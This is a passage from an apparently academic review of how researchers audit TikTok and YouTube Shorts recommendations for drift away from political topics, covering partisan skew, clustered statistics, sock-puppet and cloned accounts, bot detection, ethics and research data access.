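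The researchers tested the model on 350 videos they had labelled by hand. It identified the topic correctly in 95 to 98 per cent of cases and the stance in 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the topic. Including transcripts raised accuracy by about two percentage points on topic and six on stance. The researchers found the test videos through searches such as "proof earth is flat", and they acknowledge that this may have favoured clear-cut cases.

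The model's topic errors were all false positives. For climate change, these must have been rare in the audit itself, well under 1 per cent, because the model labelled only a handful of videos in the feeds as climate videos.

#### Three kinds of drift

Pecher and colleagues divide each account's viewing into half-hour blocks, add up the videos from accounts with the same interest, and fit a trend to the results. They define drift using three ratios.

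- **Preference-aligned drift** concerns matching and unrelated videos, with cooking counted as a match.
- **Polarisation-topic drift** concerns the polarising topic and cooking, on a scale from 1 (all polarising) to −1 (all cooking).
- **Polarisation-stance drift** concerns the two stances, on a scale from 1 (all "support") to −1 (all "oppose").

If S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing videos, a score with these end points is

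stance score = (S − O) / (S + O)

A feed with 15 supporting and 85 opposing videos would score −0.7. The score doesn't reflect the total number of videos, so a block with a single vaccine video scores either 1 or −1.

The number of videos on the polarising topic is a better guide than preference-aligned drift to whether a feed kept its starting topic. Cooking counts as an interest, so an account trained only on vaccination that ended up with nothing but recipes would show strong preference-aligned drift, and the researchers would describe its feed as well personalised.

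### Cooking takes over, except from politics

In the group that trained on both interests, the share of matching videos rose quickly to around 70 per cent, and almost all of them were about cooking. The polarising topics hardly appeared, except for US politics, which kept a small share. The additional 25 videos after the third day made little difference.

Accounts trained only on a polarising topic are more informative, because their training did not favour cooking. Their feeds contained very different amounts of each topic over the 15 days.

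| Topic | Videos on the topic, eight accounts | Per account per day | Uses of the topic's main hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | 31.1 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | 0.6 million |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 | 22.3 million |
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | 1.2 million |

An appendix to the study gives lower counts of 3,010, 472, 121 and 3, perhaps because it leaves out repeats or covers different accounts. The topics rank in the same order in both sets of counts.

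The climate accounts averaged less than one climate video each in more than two weeks. The vaccine accounts received a few vaccine videos at the start, and cooking had taken over half of their feeds by the end. The flat-earth accounts received a growing number of flat-earth videos until about the fifth day, when cooking overtook them. The researchers call this a neutralising effect.

US politics did not follow this pattern. After the first day, videos that matched the accounts' interests rose to between 60 and 80 per cent of the feed. Cooking settled at about a quarter and never overtook politics. The balance between the two stayed stable for the rest of the audit, except near the end of the third and sixth days, when matching videos fell to about 20 per cent and TikTok seemed to be testing other subjects.

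Contested subjects fared very differently in the audit, and the most plainly political one did best. The audit therefore doesn't support the idea that TikTok pushes viewers away from political content as a whole. This doesn't contradict the Shorts audits, which used viewers with no history and, in the case of the South China Sea, a much narrower subject.

### Why the four topics fared so differently

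Pecher and colleagues considered whether a topic's popularity could explain the results. They took the ten most common relevant hashtags from the training videos on each topic and added up how often people had used them on TikTok. Vaccination and US politics were fairly close, at 22 million and 31 million uses, but the politics accounts received about 40 times as many videos on their topic as the vaccination accounts did on theirs. The researchers conclude that popularity cannot be the only cause.

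The comparison between vaccination and politics supports that conclusion, as does flat earth, which had the smallest hashtag total but the second-largest presence in the feeds. However, the written summary of the check does not match its figures. It describes cooking and US politics as similar in popularity, although cooking's total of 177.6 million is nearly six times that of US politics. It also groups flat earth with vaccination, which has about 38 times as many uses.

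A hashtag total is also a weak measure of what a feed can recommend, because it accumulates over years. People probably used many of the vaccine hashtags during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a feed that prioritizes recent videos would have had few vaccine videos to choose from in September 2025. American politics produces new videos every day, and that month was exceptional because a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September. The politics accounts on both sides received bursts of as many as 400 to 500 political videos in the same periods, which suggests that news drove the supply.

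The topics also differ in breadth, as the seed groups on Shorts did. The model's instructions defined US politics as anything related to the country's politics, elections and other political issues. The training searches were much narrower, and all named Donald Trump. A feed that moved from Trump's tax cuts to a local school-board dispute would still have counted as on topic.

#### Competition with cooking

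Using cooking as the only neutral topic creates a further problem. The researchers acknowledge that cooking turned out to be very popular and that one neutral topic may not represent the complex behaviour of real users. The accounts also liked every cooking video they were shown, which kept training them on cooking throughout the audit. According to the appendix, the feeds of the climate accounts included about 1,200 cooking videos and three climate videos. If these figures cover the eight accounts that trained on climate change alone, those accounts had liked about 200 climate videos in training and about 1,200 cooking videos since, which made them mainly cooking accounts.

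The gaming and food experiment shows that one popular interest can displace much of another even when neither subject is contested. Food took up 52 per cent of the feed when it was an account's only interest. When Baumann and colleagues gave accounts both interests, gaming took 49 per cent and food only 18 per cent, although the accounts responded to both in the same way. Gaming did not drive food out completely, whereas cooking drove out climate change completely and vaccination almost completely.

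Baumann and colleagues suggest that an imbalance might grow because an account can only like what it is shown, so a topic that appears rarely gets few chances to gain more recommendations. They chose gaming and food from a broader range of topics because videos about them were common enough to train on. A rare subject such as beekeeping might well have disappeared from the feed as fast as vaccination did.

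#### Signs of a rule about climate change

Climate change is the topic for which deliberate demotion is most plausible. Pecher and colleagues often found, especially for climate change, that TikTok blocked their candidate search phrases with a message that the topic was unavailable because of its nature, and they dropped those phrases. TikTok evidently restricts some climate phrases in search, and it may apply a related restriction to the feed, perhaps to limit false claims. The apparently small supply of climate videos, at 1.2 million hashtag uses, seems a weaker explanation, because flat earth had half as many and stayed in the feeds for days.

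The existing data could narrow down these explanations. GPT-4.1 labelled each video only as the account's own topic, cooking or "other", so political videos in the vaccine accounts' feeds were labelled "other". Relabelling all of the more than 80,000 videos for all five topics would show how much political content reached accounts not trained on it. That share could stand in for the base rate, and subtracting it would show how much of the 5,117 came from training. A new audit could also test for a rule about vaccines by adding a neutral topic as rare as vaccination.

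### Which side of a topic survives

Accounts trained on videos debunking the flat-earth theory received only about eight flat-earth videos each over 15 days, if the reported average is per account. The four debunking accounts would then have received about 32 of the 735 flat-earth videos, leaving about 176 for each account trained as a believer. Most of the flat-earth videos that the believer accounts received supported the theory. Accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos received about two vaccine videos each, fewer than those trained on pro-vaccine videos.

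The believers also received 53 debunking videos, more than the debunkers did. A recommender may detect an interest in flat earth more easily than an interest in refuting it. People who watch debunking videos probably also watch other science clips, so the feed can show them many other topics. The researchers mention a simpler possibility, that the platform has more of the videos that survived.

Accounts on both sides of US politics received about the same number of political videos, mostly from their own side, with no drift towards either. The four accounts that trained on both sides in January 2026 liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally, but their feeds leaned strongly to the left. The stance score moved from about −0.7 to about −0.8, meaning opposing videos rose from roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the political total.

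Pecher and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for this imbalance, but it exaggerates the certainty because the videos came from only four accounts, all scrolling during the same nine days of news. The model also had to label every political video "support" or "oppose", with no neutral option, so it could have counted a plain news report about an unpopular Trump administration decision as opposition. The researchers say that events in the country may explain part of the result and that an audit would need to run for months to establish a lasting tendency.

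### The opposite tilt in 2024

Ibrahim and colleagues found a tilt the other way before the 2024 presidential election. Every week from late April to early November, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones with simulated locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Nine were trained on Democratic channels, nine on Republican ones, and three, all in Georgia, were not trained. After a day of training, the accounts scrolled the For You page for six days. The study uses more than 280,000 recommendations from 323 of the 567 runs. The other runs failed because TikTok detected the account or the phone lost its connection.

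The Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than the Democratic-trained accounts did from theirs. The Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. These figures are probably percentage points, since the earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, defines bias as the difference between two recommendation rates.

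*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that attacks on Democrats made up 14.2 per cent of what the Democratic-trained accounts received, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8 per cent of what the Republican-trained accounts received. A survey of 1,008 American TikTok users gave a similar result, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to report seeing favourable videos about their own side.

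Three language models labelled videos from their English transcripts, which TikTok supplied for only 26 per cent of the recommendations. The researchers found that videos with and without transcripts had similar partisan mixes, but the models still missed political messages in pictures, tone of voice or other languages.

They also matched the Democratic and Republican training channels by followers and likes, but could not match them by type. The Republican channels were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders. If an independent commentator's audience watches more commentary from the same side than a senator's audience does, that alone would lead a recommender that learns from viewing habits to produce part of the difference.

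To test whether popularity explained the tilt, the researchers built 48 models to predict what the accounts would have received based on engagement alone. The actual tilt was larger than every model predicted. However, the models used visible figures such as likes, comments, shares and followers, not watch time. Engagement could still be the cause if people watch attacks on Democrats to the end without liking them. The team says it cannot tell whether the tilt comes from deliberate design, the system's response to the available videos, or both.

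#### Skew and drift measure different things

These figures describe partisan skew and cannot answer the question about drift. For skew, a researcher compares accounts with opposite training over the same period:

skew = own-side share for Republican accounts − own-side share for Democratic accounts

For drift, a researcher compares the same accounts at different times:

drift = topic share on a later day − topic share on the first day

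Suppose politics falls from 60 to 10 per cent of the feed within a week in both groups, while the Republican accounts receive five points more own-side content than the other group every day. The skew stays constant despite the steep drift, so a platform could demote politics without changing the skew.

Ibrahim and colleagues pool six days of recommendations in their main figures, so the figures do not show whether political content faded over that period. They compare the two parties and include no accounts trained on general topics such as football or cookery. Comparing the trained and untrained accounts in Georgia day by day would measure how well a political interest persists in TikTok's recommendations.

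The difference in how accounts behaved may explain another disagreement. In the 2025 audit by Pecher and colleagues, single-stance accounts received only occasional videos from the other side, while the Democratic-trained accounts in the 2024 audit received many. The 2025 accounts skipped opposing videos after a second or two and liked the rest. Dolan reports that the 2024 accounts watched every recommended video for ten seconds, so attacks on Democrats got as much watch time as defences of them.

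#### Did TikTok change its recommender in between?

TikTok's American business changed hands between the September 2025 and January 2026 audits, but this is unlikely to explain why the tilt reversed. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from July, quotes a company letter of 6 March in which the new joint venture "is retraining" the algorithm on US user data. The retraining was therefore still under way about two months after the January accounts started scrolling. According to the opinion's summary, the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but no date for the change is public.

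Baumann and colleagues warn that TikTok alters its feed frequently, and 14 months passed between the end of the election audit and the January accounts. Nobody outside the company knows how much ordinary updates changed the recommender in that time.

A change in the news may be enough to explain the reversal. In 2024 a Democrat was president, and the feeds carried many attacks on Democrats. In January 2026 a Republican was president, and most of the political videos opposed the right. Both times the feeds leaned against the party in power, as they would if videos criticizing a government attract more viewers than videos supporting it. Two audits cannot establish this, especially since one of them has only four accounts for this comparison. Running the same audit in several countries with left-wing and right-wing governments could test it.

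### Whether leaving a topic is good or bad

Cakmak and colleagues treat the shift from politics to entertainment on YouTube Shorts as algorithmic bias, but Pecher and colleagues call it "a positive behaviour" when TikTok favours cooking over polarising topics. Pecher and colleagues cite the Shorts audit as agreeing with them. They describe both that audit and another study as findings about TikTok, although both examined YouTube.

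There are reasonable arguments for and against a feed that moves away from contested subjects. Pecher and colleagues worry that heavy exposure to these subjects can distort public understanding and deepen social divisions. Three of their four topics attract false claims, some dangerous. A teenager who watches a few anti-vaccine clips and then gets recipes is probably better off than one who gets a hundred more such clips. Researchers have spent years criticising platforms for leading people deeper into such material, and a feed that moves away from it avoids that problem.

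Cakmak objects that when a viewer shows an interest in public affairs by opening a clip about Taiwan's election, the platform moves them to happier videos because those earn more money. Citizens also need to know about elections and territorial disputes. If Shorts drops these subjects after one swipe, news organisations and campaigners lose an audience even though nobody has decided that their videos are harmful.

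Much of the disagreement comes from the subjects, since few people would object to less flat-earth content or welcome less election coverage. But the TikTok results do not fit the favourable reading very well. The climate accounts set up to learn about global warming lost the topic along with those set up to deny it, and all eight together received six videos on it. In the flat-earth group, the believer accounts kept receiving videos that supported the theory for days, while the debunker accounts received almost nothing on the subject. Only the vaccination results were what a health official might hope for, and there the pro-vaccine accounts lost most of their topic too. Pecher and colleagues write of "signs of topic suppression" in the same results.

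The two cases compare differently than their names suggest when judged by what the viewer wanted. A fresh session on Shorts has given the platform no sign that the viewer wants more politics, so a quick change of subject overrides very little. The TikTok accounts had searched for their topic and had liked and bookmarked 25 videos about it. A real person who did that and received no more of the topic would have more reason to complain. But the accounts also showed interest in cooking, so it is hard to tell how far TikTok ignored their first interest and how far it followed their second.

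## Sampling the feed and the limits of simulated viewers

The four TikTok accounts that Pecher and colleagues trained on both sides of US politics received mostly left-wing videos, and the p-value for that lean was about 2 × 10⁻²². The researchers counted each side's videos in half-hour blocks of viewing and tested whether the counts differed. All the blocks came from the same four feeds, so they are not independent.

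### What an audit samples

An audit samples seeds, accounts, depths, times and places, and a small sample of any of these limits the conclusion. Cakmak and colleagues used 4,542 seeds and 50 depths on Shorts, but only one kind of viewer, with no history and a fixed watch time. Ibrahim and colleagues covered 27 weeks and three American states on TikTok, but only one election. Extra seeds can't make up for a short collection period. If YouTube had been testing a new ranking model during the Shorts collection, the test might have affected every chain.

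A long chain of recommended videos samples the recommender fewer times than its length suggests, because short-video apps load recommendations in batches. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos more efficiently, intercepted the lists that the apps receive. YouTube's list contained about the next 15 Shorts, and Instagram's contained 10 to 15 videos. If Shorts works the same way in a browser, a chain of 50 contains about four batches, and a viewer's behavior can't affect the feed until the next batch loads.

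The keyframe audit by Cakmak and Agarwal stopped at depth 10, so each of its chains may have recorded a single list that YouTube drew up before the simulated viewer had watched anything except perhaps the seed. An auditor who wants to see the feed respond to behaviour should go well beyond depth 15.

### Why fifty videos are not fifty observations

Videos from one chain probably resemble each other more than videos from different chains do, so statisticians would call each chain a cluster. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case for medical practices, in which all the patients in a practice would be identical and measuring a second one would add no information.

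The intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. With m videos in each chain,

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

effective sample = number of videos / design effect

At a single watch time, the 2,124 seeds on the South China Sea each produced a chain of 50 recommendations, or 106,200 in total. If ρ, the correlation between recommendations in the same chain, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9, and the recommendations are equivalent to 18,000 independent ones (106,200 / 5.9). This effective sample size depends heavily on ρ.

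| Assumed correlation within a chain | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 106,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 71,300 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 30,800 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 50 | 2,124 |

The intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.2, but it notes that the range is very wide, and its clusters are groups of students rather than chains of videos. Cakmak and colleagues could estimate ρ for Shorts from the chains they already have.

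Their main finding holds either way, because a change from mostly politics to mostly entertainment would be as obvious with 2,124 independent videos as with 18,000. The correction doesn't apply to a single point on a depth curve, because each chain supplies only one video at each depth. It applies when researchers pool depths, as Cakmak and Agarwal did. At the same correlation, their 5,000 recommendations per group are equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones.

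#### More seeds or longer chains

Lengthening the chains soon adds little to the effective sample. With 2,124 chains and a within-chain correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample is about 11,200 at depth 10, 18,000 at depth 50 and 19,500 at depth 100, and it cannot exceed 2,124 / 0.1 = 21,240. If the researchers had spread the 106,200 recommendations from depth 50 over 10,620 chains of ten, the effective sample would have been about 55,900.

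The extra chains would take longer to run because each seed requires opening and closing the browser, which added about 26 seconds in a speed test by Dagtas and colleagues. At 3 seconds per video, the shorter chains would take about 165 browser-hours instead of 104, but would provide three times the information. Finding 10,620 Shorts about the South China Sea would be harder.

#### Accounts that scroll for days

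Trained accounts form much larger clusters than Shorts chains, so small correlations within a cluster increase the standard error more. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard error when each cluster has 1,000 observations. The gaming and food accounts of Baumann and colleagues each watched about 3,000 videos.

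The eight politics accounts in the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues received 5,117 political videos, or about 640 each. If videos within an account have a correlation of 0.1, that total is equivalent to about 79 independent videos. The four accounts that trained on both sides can't provide the equivalent of more than 4 / 0.1 = 40 independent videos, however long they scroll. A feed that leans 85 or 90 per cent one way would still stand out from an even split in a sample of 40, so the lean probably isn't due to chance. But this calculation does not correct for the news that all four accounts shared.

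A simple remedy is to calculate one average per chain or account and compare those averages. Another is to model how recommendations change over the sequence, as *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) did. Its bots opened a random video in YouTube's French news section, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded 20 recommendations at each step.

### How much two identical viewers differ

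The noise floor is the difference between two identical runs of the same audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) measured it with two new accounts that ran at the same time, appeared to be in the United States, and watched every video to the end or for two minutes. The study compared hashtags using the Jaccard index, which is the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the number of distinct hashtags across both.

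The two feeds were only about 10 per cent similar on average, and the similarity fell as the accounts watched more. Boeker and Urman's earlier study, which the team was trying to reproduce, had found 35 per cent. An auditor who finds 10 per cent similarity between the feeds of a politics account and a gaming account therefore hasn't shown that the accounts' interests affected what they were shown.

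The noise floor depends on the measure, so each measure of drift needs its own. When Mosnar and colleagues counted two videos as similar if they had at least one matching hashtag, including a hashtag contained in a longer one, the American control accounts were 80 to 90 per cent alike.

Feeds drift even for accounts with no declared interests. Mosnar and colleagues compared the popularity of the first 125 videos in a feed with that of the last 125. Popularity fell by 70 per cent for accounts that watched videos on chosen subjects for longer, and by 64 per cent for control accounts, which watched the same fraction of every video. Without the controls, the whole 70 per cent fall would have looked like an effect of the viewers' interests.

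An auditor of Shorts could estimate the noise floor of D(d) from existing recordings by randomly splitting the South China Sea seeds into two halves and computing D(d) between them. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large D(d) gets by chance, and the difference between political and general seeds should fall well outside that range. The test doesn't cover differences between collection dates. Controlling for those requires running the two groups at the same time.

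### The main experiment on audit methods

Chandio and colleagues changed one setting at a time to study how an auditor's choices affect the results. Their experiment used long videos on the main YouTube site and is several years old. The recommendations covered scandals involving Will Smith, Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, which suggests the team collected them around 2022.

Each sock puppet first watched 32 training videos. The niche training set contained fringe videos, such as flat-earth clips, averaging 25,000 views. The mainstream set contained popular videos on the same topics, averaging 5.9 million views. The puppet then opened either a niche seed video with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with 3.8 million, and followed the recommendations down to the tenth level.

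#### Synchronised crawls

Each crawl ran alongside another that used the alternative setting, and the two reached the same position in their respective trees within seconds of each other. All the crawls came from one location and used a fixed server address, so that YouTube servers in one region answered them. New uploads, breaking news and regional differences should therefore have affected both crawls equally.

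The researchers recorded at least four trees for each setting in a test. They measured how much trees with the same setting differed from each other, which gives the noise floor, and how much trees with different settings differed:

effect = average difference between groups − average difference within groups

If trees with different seeds differ by 3.5 million views and trees with the same seed differ by 2 million, the effect of the seed is 1.5 million views. The team calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval by resampling, and repeated the analysis for channel diversity and the similarity of video descriptions.

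Their own figures show why the timing matters. Two of their tests include trees that watched 25 per cent of each video, with the same training set and seed. The recommended videos averaged 9.55 million views in one test and 14.11 million in the other, a wider gap than any that came from changing the seed or training set. A researcher who recorded one setting in March and the other in May could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of the setting.

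#### What mattered and what did not

The table gives the effects on the average number of views of the recommended videos, in millions.

| Setting changed | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, after mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after niche training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Training set, mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set, niche seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
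| Cookies instead of a login | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Cleared instead of kept watch history | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
| Level 1 or level 10 of the tree | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |

A negative effect means that trees with different settings differed less than identical ones did, so it is probably noise.

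The seed video mattered more than the training history. Chandio and colleagues attribute this to a strong recency bias, meaning that the latest video can outweigh many earlier ones. But the comparison favours the seed, because the researchers chose two seeds on unrelated topics to maximise the difference between them, while the two training sets covered the same topics. They also used only one seed of each kind, so the size of the effect may depend on those two videos.

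Browsers that kept YouTube's cookies received much the same recommendations as logged-in accounts, which saves researchers the cost of buying accounts. This does not show that the fresh sessions in the Shorts audits match a logged-in viewer, because those sessions have neither a login nor old cookies. They are closer to the accounts with a cleared history, which received more popular videos than accounts that kept theirs. This is another reason to expect popular videos in a fresh session, whatever the seed.

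Watching less of each video made no detectable difference to recommendations, and the researchers conclude that watching 10 per cent has the same effect as watching all of it. However, they compared only neighbouring watch lengths, not 10 per cent with the full video, and had about four trees on each side of a comparison. The intervals are wide enough to hide an effect as large as some of those from changing the training set, and several small effects between neighbouring lengths could add up.

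Depth mattered most. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first level and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. In contrast, Dagtas and colleagues found that popularity rose with depth for long videos about the South China Sea. Their chains started from a search on a niche dispute and had no training history, so the direction of this drift probably depends on the starting point.

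#### How much carries over to short videos

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on Shorts. In the closest study, which is about collecting Shorts and long videos efficiently, Dagtas and colleagues kept the login, cookies and location fixed.

Findings about seeds and watch time on long videos probably don't apply to short ones. On Shorts, the seed had almost no influence on the next video, and on TikTok the accumulated history mattered far more than the current clip. Chandio and colleagues suggest that partial watching was enough because YouTube counts a view after about 30 seconds, which may be less than 10 per cent of a long video, but 10 per cent of a 30-second Short is only 3 seconds. Dagtas and colleagues did find that simulated watch time had an effect on Shorts, and Mosnar and colleagues found that watching was the strongest signal on TikTok, especially when an account played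 a video four times.

An auditor could apply the same method here by opening a political seed and a matched general seed at the same moment, each in two identical sessions. The auditor could then compare the differences within each pair of sessions with the differences between the pairs.

### Cloned accounts

Synchronised accounts start at the same time and follow the same script, but their histories soon differ because the feed serves them different videos. After a week of training, two such accounts may have little in common. Kaplan and colleagues solved this problem by copying accounts.

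The researchers ran the TikTok app on emulated Android phones and intercepted the data it exchanged with TikTok's servers. To clone an account, they recorded the messages that reported what it had watched or skipped, changed them to appear to come from a new account, and resent them. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. The method copies viewing in the For You feed but not searches.

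To check the method, the researchers trained one account on cooking videos, cloned it four times and requested the next 200 videos for each account through a channel that does not register viewing. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and considerably more than three untrained accounts did. With 200 videos per account, the researchers could have missed a gap of about ten percentage points between a clone and the original. They also tested only one original account, on one topic.

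#### What cloning showed

The main study covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 recommendations and watched only those on topic. By then, 38 to 45 per cent of the feed was on topic. Untrained accounts received 8.5 per cent cooking videos and 1.5 per cent each for fitness and betting. These estimates of base rates help explain why cooking so easily displaced vaccination and climate change in the audit by Pecher and colleagues.

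The researchers then cloned the accounts and had the copies behave differently. In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5 per cent of videos shown to clones that kept watching it, 16 per cent for clones that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for clones that marked the videos "Not Interested". The last figure was close to the level of an untrained account. When some accounts in the main study started watching their topic again, it often returned to their feeds, most reliably for cooking and least reliably for betting.

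The significance tests treat the 400 videos from each pair of clones as independent. A correlation of only 0.01 between videos from the same account would reduce the effective sample size from 400 to about 134, and the gap between 30.5 and 16 per cent would barely remain significant at the 99 per cent level the researchers used. The five repetitions per topic are better evidence than any single test.

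#### What it adds as a control

A cloned account has the same history as the original, so any later difference between them must come from the change in behaviour or from chance. Kaplan and colleagues also cloned an untrained account that had skipped 200 videos and ran the clone beside a brand-new account. This separates the effect of an interest from that of having used the app for a while.

Nobody seems to have used cloning to study political drift, but the design is straightforward. A researcher could build one account with a neutral history, clone it many times, and have half the clones watch 25 videos about an election and half watch 25 about a non-political subject with a similar base rate and supply. If politics then faded from the feeds faster than the other subject, differences in the accounts' histories could not explain it. The researcher would need several original accounts, since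 clones of a single account share whatever is peculiar about its history.

An app update could also break the method, which relies on getting around the app's encryption and reproducing its security signatures.

### What simulated viewers get wrong

#### New accounts

Pecher and colleagues warn that TikTok may show new accounts more unfamiliar material to find out what they like. An audit could then mistake this exploration for drift away from politics. The best safeguard is a control account of the same age, such as a cloned baseline, because exploration that affects political and general accounts equally cancels out of the comparison. Longer runs also help. In experiments by Mosnar and colleagues, when accounts liked videos that matched their interests, the share of such videos in their feeds fell for about the first 1,000 videos and then rose sharply.

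*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) reports that YouTube's homepage showed no recommendations until the viewer had watched something, so the researchers started each sock puppet on a sports clip. They studied whether visits to political news sites also change what YouTube recommends. If so, a clean browser lacks browsing history that can shape real viewers' recommendations.

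#### Detection

A platform that recognises a bot may ban it or quietly serve it a different feed. TikTok banned five accounts during the audit by Mosnar and colleagues and 15 more after it ended. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. The researchers suspect that their proxy servers led to the bans, as some were not in the countries the provider claimed. Pecher and colleagues had none of their 68 accounts banned, so careful preparation seems to help.

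A quietly altered feed is harder to detect than a ban, so Mosnar and colleagues checked for problems by requesting the bot accounts' data under the GDPR, the European data protection law. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly. Most of the likes and follows were missing, but this was also true of ordinary accounts that used only the website, so it was probably not a response to bots.

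The accounts in the audit by Pecher and colleagues also used TikTok's website. If TikTok was still ignoring likes there in September 2025, the accounts showed their interests mainly by watching videos to the end. The cooking results would still show how the feed responded to watch time, but the accounts would have given TikTok a weaker signal than the audit's design suggests.

#### Website and app

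Kaplan and colleagues report that about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, but it is unknown whether the feed works the same way on the website. They used emulated phones, the best solution so far, while the Shorts audits all used a browser. Opening a few hundred seeds in the app and the browser at the same time, and comparing the difference with the noise floor, would show whether using a browser changes the results.

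#### One place and one month

Location strongly affected TikTok feeds. On the strict hashtag measure, most feeds outside the United States were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. Dagtas and colleagues describe location as the one factor they could not control for. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its sock puppets on machines physically in the country, set the browser's language to Kyrgyz and used each puppet only once. This avoids unreliable proxies but requires local partners in every country.

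Audit results also go out of date. Boeker and Urman found that following a creator was the strongest signal on TikTok, and that watching more than 75 per cent of a video added little. Mosnar and colleagues found otherwise in early 2025. TikTok may have changed, but the team also found flaws in the older work, where some bots spent less time on videos that matched their simulated interests than on other videos. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the common weaknesses of current audits.

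Auditors should repeat the same audit every few months in several countries and publish their code and the recommendations they record. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on their replication, partly because one earlier team's code was incomplete and another's was no longer online.

#### Viewers who never get bored

A script scrolls through all 50 videos in a chain, but a bored person may close the app early. If 5 per cent of viewers left at each swipe, only about 8 per cent would reach depth 50, so drift near the end of a chain would affect few people. An auditor could weight the drift measured at each depth by the share of real viewers who get that far.

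Scripted behaviour is also too uniform. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* replaced the script with a language model that played one of 14 personas built from census and political survey data. The researchers ran 1,120 of these accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but declared different ages, genders or locations, so the researchers could test how X responded to each detail.

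The same approach could make a political viewer more realistic on Shorts, though a model may simulate a bored teenager inaccurately. The agents on X could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but apparently could not leave the feed. Replaying real users' histories is another way to make bots more realistic.

#### Advertisements

In the TikTok audit by Mosnar and colleagues, about one video in four was an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream. In a session of 250 videos, that leaves about 175 ordinary recommendations. Researchers should label the advertisements, exclude them from the topic shares and count depth in recommendations only. They should also report how many advertisements each group of seeds received, because a platform might place fewer of them beside political videos.

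### Terms of service and ethics

Automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Mosnar et al. and Pecher et al. rely on Article 40(12) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which they read as permitting such accounts for research on systemic risks. In the United States, the researchers who ran the AI agents on X cite the federal court decision *Sandvig v. Barr* and worked with a law clinic. Even after a favourable ruling, a platform can still close the accounts.

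The bots also affect other people, because the bots' views and likes feed into the recommender. To limit this, Kaplan and colleagues avoided likes, comments and follows, and Mosnar and colleagues undid whatever they could afterwards. Pecher and colleagues identified 36 possible risks in workshops with ethics and legal experts, including the collection of personal data.

Large audits may cost advertisers money too. If one in five positions in the 60-second chains that Cakmak and colleagues recorded on Shorts was an advertisement, their script played about 45,000 advertisements that nobody saw. Chandio and colleagues skipped advertisements whenever they could and viewed only about 4,500 videos.

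## Data from platforms and from real users

TikTok, YouTube and Meta can record which videos they showed to whom, in what order, and how long each person watched. With this data, a researcher could measure drift from political and general videos in millions of real sessions. The logs might also show whether a political clip dropped out of a feed because of a rule or because the system predicted that viewers would swipe past it. None of the audits of Shorts or TikTok had these logs. Researchers outside the companies have to rely on research interfaces, public view counts, and the viewing histories that users download and share.

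### Research interfaces

A research interface lets approved researchers search a company's database for public posts and see details such as the caption, the date and the number of views. A researcher can find out that a clip about Taiwan's election has 40,000 views, but not who saw it or what the feed showed them next, so nobody can rebuild a recommendation chain from this data.

YouTube's official interface does not return Shorts recommendations, so the Shorts auditors used scripts to scroll through the feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* attributes the earlier boom in YouTube audits mainly to functions that the interface no longer offers. Other platforms have also reduced access. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

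TikTok and Meta now run research interfaces for vetted researchers. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of a feed these interfaces cover. They ran one sock puppet account on Instagram's Explore feed from July 2024 to the US election in November, and another on TikTok's For You feed for seven weeks around the German election of February 2025. Both followed political accounts and liked election posts. A program saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, which included more than 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in the research interfaces.

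| | TikTok For You | Instagram Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available per post, compared with the browser | 17% | 42% |
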